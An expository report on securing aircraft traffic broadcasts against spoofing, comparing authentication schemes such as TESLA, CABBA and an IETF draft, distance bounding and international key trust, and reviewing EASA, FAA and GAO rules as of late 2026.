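A detector trained on ordinary flights cannot distinguish a genuine flight from a good copy. Cryptography could do so by adding to each message a code that only the real sender can compute, usually a digital signature. Each aircraft would compute signatures with a secret private key and publish a matching public key that anyone could use to check them. Websites prove their identity this way, but ADS-B messages are too short to hold a signature.

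### Why a signature does not fit

An ADS-B message has 112 bits, of which 56 hold data such as position or speed. A signature of standard strength has 512 bits and would need the data part of ten more messages. An aircraft transmits about 6.2 messages a second, and each one occupies the channel for 120 microseconds, so 100 aircraft take up about 7% of the channel. Signing every message separately would raise this to about 82%, on a frequency that also carries transponder replies.

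One signature can cover many messages. If an aircraft signed its messages in five-second batches of 31, each signature would add ten messages, about a third more. But the receiver would need all 41 messages to check the signature. Ngamboé, Niu and colleagues (2023) assume in *CABBA* that 6.4% of messages are lost at the distances where TCAS issues commands. At that rate, all 41 would arrive only about 7% of the time.

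A message authentication code is much shorter than a signature, but the sender and receiver must share a secret key. Every aircraft and ground station in the world would have to hold that key, and anyone who extracted it from one unit could imitate any aircraft. In July 2025, Colombia and other Latin American states proposed integrity codes of this kind in ICAO's *ADS-B Aeronautical Data Security Strategy*, along with a study of encryption. Encryption would have the same problem with shared keys, and existing receivers could no longer read the positions.

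### Releasing the key after use

The TESLA protocol (Timed Efficient Stream Loss-tolerant Authentication) avoids a shared secret by making each key public once it is too late to misuse it:

1. Before departure, the transponder divides the flight into intervals of, say, five seconds. It picks a random key K_N for the last interval and works backwards with K_i = F(K_{i+1}) until it reaches K_0. F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
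2. The transponder signs K_0 with the aircraft's private key and broadcasts both. This one signature vouches for every later key.
3. During interval i, the transponder adds a short code to each message, computed from the message and K_i.
4. Receivers store the messages, which they cannot check yet.
5. In the next interval, the transponder broadcasts K_i. A receiver applies F to it i times, and if the result is K_0, the key is genuine. The receiver then recomputes the codes and compares them with those it stored.

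Anyone can compute valid codes with K_i after its release, so receivers reject messages that arrive later with such codes. Losing a key message does little harm, because a receiver can calculate the missing key from a later key.

The method depends on clocks, which aircraft normally set by satellite. If false signals set a receiver's clock back by six seconds, the receiver could accept forgeries made with a key that the sending aircraft had already released. The attacker would also have to stop the receiver from picking up the released key.

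SAT, an early adaptation to ADS-B, lengthened each message to make room for an authentication code and sent keys and certificates separately. According to Ngamboé and colleagues, this added about 35% to ADS-B traffic. The codes had only 16 bits, so an attacker who filled the whole channel for five seconds could try about half of the 65,536 possible values.

### Extra bits in the phase of the signal

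A transponder sends each ADS-B bit as a pulse in either the first or the second half of a microsecond. With phase overlay, it also shifts the radio wave within each pulse to one of eight phases, which adds three bits per pulse, or 336 per message. Of these, 204 remain for data after synchronisation and error correction. Older receivers use only the timing of the pulses, so they should still read the original message. SESAR's *Final project report* called the technique a promising way to extend ADS-B, and the American equipment standard has included it as an option since 2020.

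CABBA, designed by Ngamboé and colleagues, combines TESLA with phase overlay. The pulses carry the ordinary message, and their phase carries its authentication code. Separate packets carry the released keys, their signatures and the aircraft's certificate, which is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to that aircraft.

The researchers used traffic recorded near Paris Orly on 3 August 2023 to estimate how much extra transmission CABBA would require. It increased the number of packets by an average of 1.6% to 3.8%, depending on how often aircraft sent signatures and certificates. Transmission time would increase by more than this, because packets with signatures last about twice as long as ordinary ones. At 6.2 ordinary messages a second, an aircraft would transmit for about 5% to 13% longer, still well below SAT's 35%.

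A receiver must wait for the key, and the average delay is

Δ = (T/2)(1 + 2p + 4p²)

where T is the time between keys and p is the chance of losing a key message. With T = 5 seconds and p = 6.4%, the delay is 2.9 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 400 knots cover about 600 metres in that time. The delay matters less for an aircraft that the receiver has followed for minutes, because only its latest messages are still unchecked.

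Ngamboé and colleagues tested compatibility in a laboratory, using a portable receiver for light aircraft and a certified Collins unit that combines TCAS, a transponder and ADS-B. Both displayed the test aircraft correctly. The researchers transmitted ordinary messages with codes carried in the signal's phase, but not the longer key and certificate packets, which they expected older receivers to ignore. They also did not test with interference or in flight.

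*ADS-B Authentication* (Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further. It is a draft submitted to the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, and two of the CABBA researchers co-wrote it. The August 2026 version has no official status and cites only the CABBA laboratory test as evidence of compatibility.

The draft encodes all the added data in the phase of ordinary messages, so authentication needs no extra transmissions. Each message carries a 28-bit code and a time stamp, and most also repeat the data from one or two earlier messages, which helps receivers when the channel is crowded. An attacker who filled the channel for five seconds would have about one chance in 6,400 of guessing a valid code for a single false message.

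The signed key takes 814 bits, spread over five messages. If 6.4% of messages are lost, a receiver gets all five about 72% of the time, so the draft recommends additional error correction. Moskowitz and colleagues expect that many modern avionics units would need only new firmware, and that older equipment in light aircraft would probably need replacing.

| Design | Extra transmission time | Delay before a message can be checked | Existing receivers |
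|---|---|---|---|
| One signature per five-second batch | About a third | Until the whole batch arrives | Should read the original messages |
| SAT | About 35% | Until the next key, every 5 s | Compatible in a test with receiver software |
| CABBA | About 5% to 13% | 3 s on average | Two receivers read its ordinary messages in a laboratory |
| IETF draft | None | At least 3 s on average | Relies on the CABBA test |

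*TBRD* (2025) applies TESLA to Remote ID, so that a receiver can check a small drone's earlier broadcasts once the next key arrives.

### What a valid code does not prove

A valid authentication code shows which aircraft sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. But an aircraft with a spoofed satellite receiver or corrupted avionics would also send its false position with a valid code. Ngamboé's doctoral thesis (2025) therefore combines CABBA with the xLSTM detector, which can flag implausible data from authenticated aircraft.

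Satellite navigation signals could also be authenticated. Europe's Galileo system already uses TESLA to authenticate its navigation data, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and replay them late, which shifts the position that a receiver calculates. *Insights into Xona Pulsar LEO PNT* (2025) describes how a newer commercial system also protects the timing. Its satellites invert a few elements of the ranging signal in a pattern that nobody else can predict. The receiver stores a second of signal and checks the pattern after the satellite reveals it. This would protect the position a drone calculates for itself, but the positions other aircraft report would still depend on their own receivers.

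Replaying an old ADS-B broadcast would fail because the key for its authentication code is already public. An attacker could still block a message and resend it within the same interval. Without a time stamp, a four-second delay would place an aircraft flying at 450 knots more than 900 metres behind its true position. The one-second time stamp in the IETF draft reduces this error. But under the draft, receivers are also expected to accept duplicate and late messages, because some ground stations and satellites legitimately relay them.

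Authentication does not prevent jamming and gives a jammer a new target. An attacker who blocked only the signed keys could leave a receiver with traffic whose identity it cannot confirm. If the receiver discarded that traffic, brief jamming would hide real aircraft.

### Aircraft without the feature

An attacker can bypass the cryptography if receivers still accept messages without it. Ngamboé and colleagues expect an agreed and compulsory standard to take at least five to ten years, after which old and new equipment would share the channel for many more. During that time, a message without an authentication code could come from an older aircraft or from an attacker imitating one, and the avoidance system would have to treat both as real aircraft.

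This downgrade problem would remain even if almost every aircraft had the new equipment. If only one aircraft in a thousand lacked it, a drone that relied on broadcasts and ignored all messages without codes would not detect that aircraft. An attacker can also imitate equipment older than ADS-B, as the ghost at Washington did, and neither CABBA nor the IETF draft would have prevented those alerts.

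A list of equipped aircraft would let receivers flag any message that used a listed address but lacked an authentication code. An attacker could still invent an unlisted address, but could no longer attach false data to a real, equipped aircraft. If two transmitters use the same address, the receiver can separate their messages into two tracks even before a certificate arrives, because their keys belong to different chains. The aircraft can then avoid both, even if the receiver cannot identify the genuine one.

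A valid authentication code can confirm that an aircraft is real, but a missing code is very weak evidence of a fake while older aircraft without the equipment are still flying. Regulators could remove this ambiguity by requiring the equipment throughout an area, but an aircraft whose transmitter had failed would still need protection.

### Proving distance as well as identity

Collision avoidance depends on an intruder's position, which proof of identity does not establish. A genuine Mode S reply contains nothing unpredictable, so the transmitter that Longo and colleagues built could prepare its reply early and appear closer than it was.

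Distance-bounding protocols require a reply that cannot be prepared in advance, which prevents an attacker from making an aircraft appear closer than it is. The interrogating aircraft would send a random number, and the other aircraft's transponder would return a code computed from that number and a secret key. An attacker without the key could only relay the number to the real aircraft and send back its reply. The relayed path cannot be shorter than the direct one, so the reply could not arrive early.

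A dishonest transponder that holds a valid key could still answer too quickly. The distance that own aircraft can be sure of is

d ≤ (c/2)(ΔT − t_min)

where ΔT is the measured time and t_min is the shortest time in which any device could produce the answer. To keep the possible error below 150 metres, the standard pause, now 128 microseconds, could be at most a microsecond longer than t_min.

TESLA could supply the secret keys. Own aircraft would measure the reply time immediately and check the code about three seconds later, when the other transponder released its key. CABBA and the IETF draft authenticate only broadcasts and include no such exchange. Adding one would require new message formats and changes to both transponders and TCAS, and a drone that only listens could not use it.

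Collision avoidance needs both an authenticated identity and a measured distance. An aircraft with a spoofed satellite position passes the identity check, and only a distance measurement can reveal the error. Without authentication, a distance measurement shows that something replied, but not which aircraft it was. The same key also has to protect both the broadcasts and the replies used to measure distance, or an attacker could combine an airliner's genuine broadcasts with false replies. Even then, the system would still rely on the altitude that the intruder reports.

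### Keys for aircraft from every country

A receiver over Europe has to check certificates from Brazil or Japan, so states must agree on whose signatures to trust. ICAO's Asia-Pacific task force on the subject first met in January 2026. A Japanese paper for that meeting, *Discussion of APAC Regional Trust Framework Implementation* (2026), compares three arrangements. A single regional authority is the simplest to use but politically difficult and a single point of failure. Separate national authorities are easier to accept, but every receiver must keep track of all of them. The paper recommends a "bridge" authority, which vouches for the national ones and lets each state keep control of its own.

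ICAO has written general rules but has no system for authenticating aircraft broadcasts. Kanada and Lu (2026) explain in *Trust Framework Panel (TFP) Progress Report* that ICAO's expert panel replaced a plan for one central framework with separate, self-governing ones, which delayed its implementation manual. Their list of uses includes messages between controllers and pilots, digital licences and satellite navigation, but not ADS-B. The panel has approved a common certificate policy, and states now have to compare their national rules with it. According to ICAO's *Report of the First Meeting of the ANS Information Assurance Task Force* (2026), some states found gaps that are hard to close because their national rules apply to every sector. The meeting could not settle what those states should do.

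Ngamboé and colleagues suggest extending the directory through which states share the keys for electronic passports. The directory is a useful precedent, but only 107 of ICAO's 193 member states take part, according to Passenger Terminal Today.

Authorities also need a way to cancel stolen keys. A thief could imitate only the aircraft whose key was stolen, but a receiver without an internet connection might not learn of the cancellation. The draft by Moskowitz and colleagues would allow certificates valid for a single flight, which limits the damage. Few transponders have secure hardware for storing keys, so the draft would initially accept less secure storage.

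The signatures may also need replacing before such a system enters service, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge them. TESLA's short codes are much less vulnerable to quantum attack. Moskowitz and colleagues find every approved quantum-resistant signature too large for ADS-B. With one of the smaller candidates under review, an aircraft's certificate data would fill about 100 consecutive messages, or 16 seconds of transmission, and a receiver that lost 6.4% of messages would almost never get them all. A ground station could download the data instead, but their draft offers no clear solution for aircraft that receive each other's messages directly.

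## What aviation rules and official reviews require

No regulator yet requires aircraft to authenticate their broadcasts. Two kinds of rule apply to traffic data, but neither was written to address false traffic. Security rules protect aircraft equipment and the organisations that run it, and performance standards limit ordinary errors.

### Security assessment of aircraft equipment

A manufacturer that wants the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to certify a new airliner must meet a cybersecurity requirement, CS 25.1319. DMD Solutions' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Airborne Systems* quotes the rule that equipment, systems and networks "must be protected from intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could harm safety. The manufacturer must also tell airlines how to maintain the protections.

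The method is in EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment*. AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance", so a manufacturer may propose another method. By the end of the assessment, the manufacturer should have found no vulnerabilities, or only ones that an attacker could not use to create an unacceptable hazard. Three industry standards give the details, each published under one number by RTCA in the US and another by EUROCAE in Europe. DO-326A/ED-202A covers the process, DO-356A/ED-203A covers the methods, and DO-355A/ED-204A covers how to maintain security in service.

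For a TCAS unit, the assessment would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer describes the unit and every route into it, such as antennas, data buses and maintenance connections.
2. It lists what a deliberate interaction could cause and how severe each result would be. On the FAA's scale for ACAS Xa, a false command to manoeuvre is major and a missing one is hazardous.
3. It chooses protective measures, builds them in and tests them.
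4. The regulator reviews the evidence and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. The manufacturer and the airline watch for new weaknesses and repeat the assessment after changes.

False radio signals count as a threat. RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018) defines unauthorised interaction to include forged data, and a false transponder reply is forged data. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, ED-202 covers the "logical effects of external systems on aircraft systems" but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. The exclusion of jamming matters for collision avoidance because jamming can hide a real aircraft.

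Accidents are also outside the definition, so the assessment would not have to consider authorised equipment that sent false replies by mistake.

A manufacturer that recognises the threat can do little to remove it, because a TCAS unit that rejected unauthenticated replies would detect no aircraft. Its assessment would therefore have to conclude that the attack is too unlikely to matter. CISA reached that conclusion in January 2025, weeks before the alerts at Washington. Manufacturers do not normally publish these assessments, so outsiders cannot tell how they have dealt with ghost aircraft.

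Most aircraft now flying were certified before the requirement existed. EASA applies it to new designs and significant changes, and ED-202 allows alternative processes for existing aircraft.

### Special conditions and the proposed American rule

The FAA has no general rule of this kind. Instead, it imposes special conditions on individual aircraft designs with features that the ordinary rules do not cover, such as onboard computer networks. GAO described the process in July 2026. The manufacturer submits a risk assessment for each condition, FAA engineers review the design, and tests on a prototype show whether the protections work. If the airline has a role in keeping the aircraft secure, it must also run a network security programme.

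Such a programme has to prevent unauthorised access, whether by external devices or from on board, and unauthorised changes to networks and software. Sending false transponder replies involves neither, so the programme does not protect against false aircraft created this way.

In August 2024, the FAA proposed *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection*, a rule that would turn its special conditions into permanent requirements for transport aeroplanes, engines and propellers. As far as public records show, the rule is still a proposal, and GAO treated it as one in July. GAO found that the current process and the proposed rule both match the seven security practices it looked for, but it did not test any avionics against an attack.

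GAO also wrote that nobody had reported a successful cyberattack on avionics. That may no longer be true, depending on what caused the Washington alerts, which is disputed.

### European rules for organisations

The European rules known as Part-IS apply to organisations rather than aircraft designs. They cover manufacturers, airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and companies that provide traffic services to drones. The two regulations, (EU) 2022/1645 and (EU) 2023/203, took effect in October 2025 and February 2026 respectively. They are binding, but EASA's explanatory material, which it updated in 2025, is not.

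EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.I.OR* (2023) covers organisations' main duties, which include assessing information security risks, treating them and running an internal reporting scheme. Organisations must also report to their authority, normally within 72 hours, any incident that could seriously endanger aviation safety. These reports could improve the poor records of false traffic, but only if crews and airlines suspect that an odd alert was deliberate.

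Organisations that face the risk of false traffic cannot control it, because the weakness is in the TCAS standard. Under Part-IS, each organisation tells its immediate partners about risks it cannot address itself, an arrangement EASA calls a functional chain. For false traffic, this chain leads back to the committees that write the TCAS standard, which Part-IS does not regulate. The rule therefore ensures that more people know about the weakness but does not require any of them to correct it.

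It is too early to judge compliance. The second regulation has applied for less than a year, and authorities do not routinely publish their inspection results.

### Integrity in ADS-B and detect-and-avoid standards

Aviation standards say a great deal about the integrity of traffic data, but they use the word in a narrow sense. The American rule on ADS-B transmitters, 14 CFR 91.227, limits how often an aircraft may broadcast a badly wrong position without a warning:

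P(position error > R and no warning) ≤ 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

The rule requires R, a radius around the reported position, to be less than 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres). The broadcast includes codes for R and this probability so that a receiver can judge whether the position is good enough to use.

These figures describe accidental equipment faults. An attacker can give a ghost aircraft the best possible codes, because the codes are ordinary data in an unauthenticated message. False satellite signals are harder to detect, because an aircraft's receiver may find them consistent with each other and report high integrity for a position that is kilometres wrong.

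The DO-365 family, RTCA's standards for larger drones, describes systems that combine an ADS-B receiver, transponder interrogation and air-to-air radar. The additional sensors reduce the problem because the drone can compare a false broadcast with its own measurements. The FAA's equipment standards for detect and avoid draw on this family, but they bind only manufacturers that apply for approval under them. The performance figures in these standards, like ASTM's, assume that traffic is not deceptive.

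For small drones, ACAS sXu leaves much of the choice of sensors to the manufacturer, and ASTM leaves it to the regulator to decide whether to accept unvalidated broadcasts. The smallest aircraft therefore have the least demanding rules on checking data, and they also have the least room for a second sensor.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

American drone operators who want to fly beyond the pilot's sight currently need a waiver or exemption, and they must show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) lists ADS-B among the technologies they can use for this, and finds that FAA planning should do more to address how drones will communicate with and avoid other aircraft.

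The FAA's Part 108 rule is meant to replace most of these case-by-case approvals. The FAA sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it was still there on 3 December, with a December deadline approaching. The final text is not public, so only the proposal can be assessed.

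The proposal's cybersecurity duties would apply to commercial operators, drone manufacturers and companies that supply automated data services, according to *Hacker No Fly Zone*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The data suppliers matter most here because a drone could rely on one of them for all its information about nearby aircraft. The duties would make it harder to break into a supplier's computers but would do little about false broadcasts that reach its receivers by radio.

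The proposed right-of-way rule could have a larger effect. According to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, drones could get priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast ADS-B or use another approved device. The FAA accepted further comments on this until 11 February 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* lists ADS-B and detect and avoid as other subjects of the reopened comment period. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Reopens Debate on Drones Flying Beyond Pilot's Line of Sight*, the agency had considered requiring ADS-B on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost.

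If the final rule keeps this approach, an aircraft's broadcast will affect whether drones must legally give way to it. Drones would have to give way to a ghost because it appears to be a broadcasting aircraft, so an attacker with a cheap transmitter could disrupt deliveries over a town. A real aircraft could lose its priority if its transmitter failed or jamming deprived it of a satellite position, and its pilot might not know. The second case is more dangerous because a drone that relies on a helicopter to give way, and cannot detect it anyway, could hit it.

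The incentive to broadcast is still useful because a transmitter makes an aircraft visible to drones that could not otherwise detect it. But the rule would be safer if it also required drones to detect some non-broadcasting aircraft, using their own sensors or ground radar, wherever such aircraft are common.

### Learned detectors and avoidance policies

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning guidance in March 2024. Under this guidance, applicants should identify the security risks that machine learning adds to a system and its training data, document how the design reduces them, and verify that the measures work. Adversarial inputs and poisoned training data are obvious examples of these risks.

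The concept paper sets no pass mark for any of this, so an applicant with a learned aircraft detector would have to decide which attacks to test, at what distances and with how large an alteration. Published research offers little help, since nobody appears to have attacked such a detector in flight. The concept paper also covers only systems that assist people or work under their supervision, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. It would not cover a drone whose neural network chooses manoeuvres unsupervised.

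The table separates what binds somebody today from what does not.

| Document | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 | Treatment of false traffic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1319 | Makers of new large aeroplanes in Europe | In force | Forged data count, jamming does not |
| AMC 20-42, DO-326A/ED-202A and companions | Nobody, but regulators accept them as a method | In use | Same |
| Part-IS | European aviation organisations | In force | Part of each organisation's risk assessment |
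| FAA special conditions | Makers of the aircraft concerned | In use | Mostly onboard networks |
| FAA rule on equipment and network security | Nobody yet | Proposed in August 2024 | Would make the special conditions permanent |
| 14 CFR 91.227 | Aircraft that must transmit ADS-B in the US | In force | Ordinary errors only |
| DO-365 family, ACAS sXu | Makers that seek approval under them | Published | Other sensors may expose it |
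| Part 108 | Nobody yet | Final text under review | Cybersecurity duties, right of way tied to broadcasts |
| EASA concept paper on machine learning | Nobody | Guidance | Asks for an assessment of risks specific to machine learning |

### The GAO review of September 2026

The FAA also runs radio-dependent systems, and GAO examined eight of them in a review published on 21 September 2026. AVweb reports that seven had no completed formal risk assessment. Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Knows Someone Could Fake Its Air Traffic Instructions* (2026), a blog's summary of the full review, says the FAA relied on one general assessment for all of them. GAO rejected this approach because systems with different designs and protections do not face the same risks.

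The blog also reports that four of the eight systems still cited a security standard superseded in 2021 and that five lacked required protections, such as those against denial of service. Its details need some caution, because it reports that the FAA had fully implemented two of seven cybersecurity goals, whereas GAO's July review counted three of seven objectives under a single goal.

GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* reports that tools for continuous monitoring exist but the FAA does not have them, and that officials gave budget constraints as a key reason. Without such tools, a ghost aircraft that appears for a few minutes and triggers one or two advisories could be gone before anyone starts looking for the transmitter.

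The FAA's computer networks have a similar gap. According to GAO's July review, an inspector general found in 2024 that the FAA was not monitoring 62 of 85 air traffic systems in near real time, and 35 of those still lacked it. Another inspector general's audit, in April 2026, covered 45 high-impact systems and found outdated security baselines and poor tracking of known weaknesses. FDD (2026) reports that the FAA accepted the audit's four recommendations and promised to carry them out by 31 December.

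GAO's summary does not name the eight systems, so the finding about seven systems is not evidence that the FAA has neglected ADS-B in particular. TCAS was almost certainly not among the eight, because airlines own it and the federal security law behind the review applies to the government's own systems. ADS-B is less certain, since the FAA operates the ground stations that receive the broadcasts. Neither appears in the review's list of abbreviations, but this is weak evidence that they were excluded, because the list also omits the Wide Area Augmentation System, a satellite navigation aid that the blog says the review discusses.

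GAO has previously reviewed the opposite ADS-B security problem, in which accurate data reaches the wrong people. Carey's Aviation Week article *GAO* reported on a review of the risks to military aircraft that reveal their positions by broadcasting.

The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's September recommendations on the FAA's behalf. According to AVweb, they include continuous monitoring for interference, spoofing and jamming, which would help with false traffic. The recommendation on authentication covers two text-message systems, ACARS and controller-pilot data link, where an attacker could send a false message cancelling a clearance. Carrying it out in full would not improve the authentication of transponder replies or ADS-B broadcasts. *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links* reports that, after GAO's report, Senator Ron Wyden criticised the FAA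 for not requiring secure communications.

### Requiring ADS-B receivers in cockpits

Auditors are asking for better protection of radio links. American lawmakers want crews to make more use of ADS-B, one of the unprotected links, by requiring receivers for it, but Congress has not yet passed that requirement.

The safety case is strong. A supporter of the mandate writes in AVweb that a receiver can show traffic up to 180 nautical miles away, updated every second. Crews could notice a developing conflict minutes before TCAS would act, when a small change of speed would solve it. The supporter also cites trials in which controllers spent noticeably less time talking to aircraft with receivers, but calls them "our trials" and is hardly neutral. The article does not mention authentication.

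Most of the traffic on such a display would be unverified. Even if TCAS could check every aircraft within 30 nautical miles, that would cover only about 3% of the displayed area, or (30/180)². A false broadcast beyond that range needs no precisely timed replies, so it is much easier to produce than a ghost that triggers a TCAS command. A ghost on the display would mostly distract the crew and prompt a call to the controller.

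The risk is greater if crews use the display to maneuver. The AVweb article recommends interval management, in which a crew adjusts its speed to keep a set distance behind another aircraft. A false position for the aircraft ahead would lead the crew to change the real spacing. If controllers also talk to these crews less, they have fewer chances to catch the error, though their radar would still show the true spacing.

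These objections do not justify rejecting the mandate. Mid-air collisions have killed people in recent years, and near misses have come close to doing so, but nobody has yet documented a crash caused by a false ADS-B broadcast. TCAS would also still check close traffic before commanding a manoeuvre. It would be better to require the receivers and make their displays distinguish positions the aircraft has confirmed by interrogation from those it has only received by broadcast. Crews could use the unconfirmed positions to look for traffic, and use interval management only with aircraft whose distance their own equipment or the controller's radar has checked.
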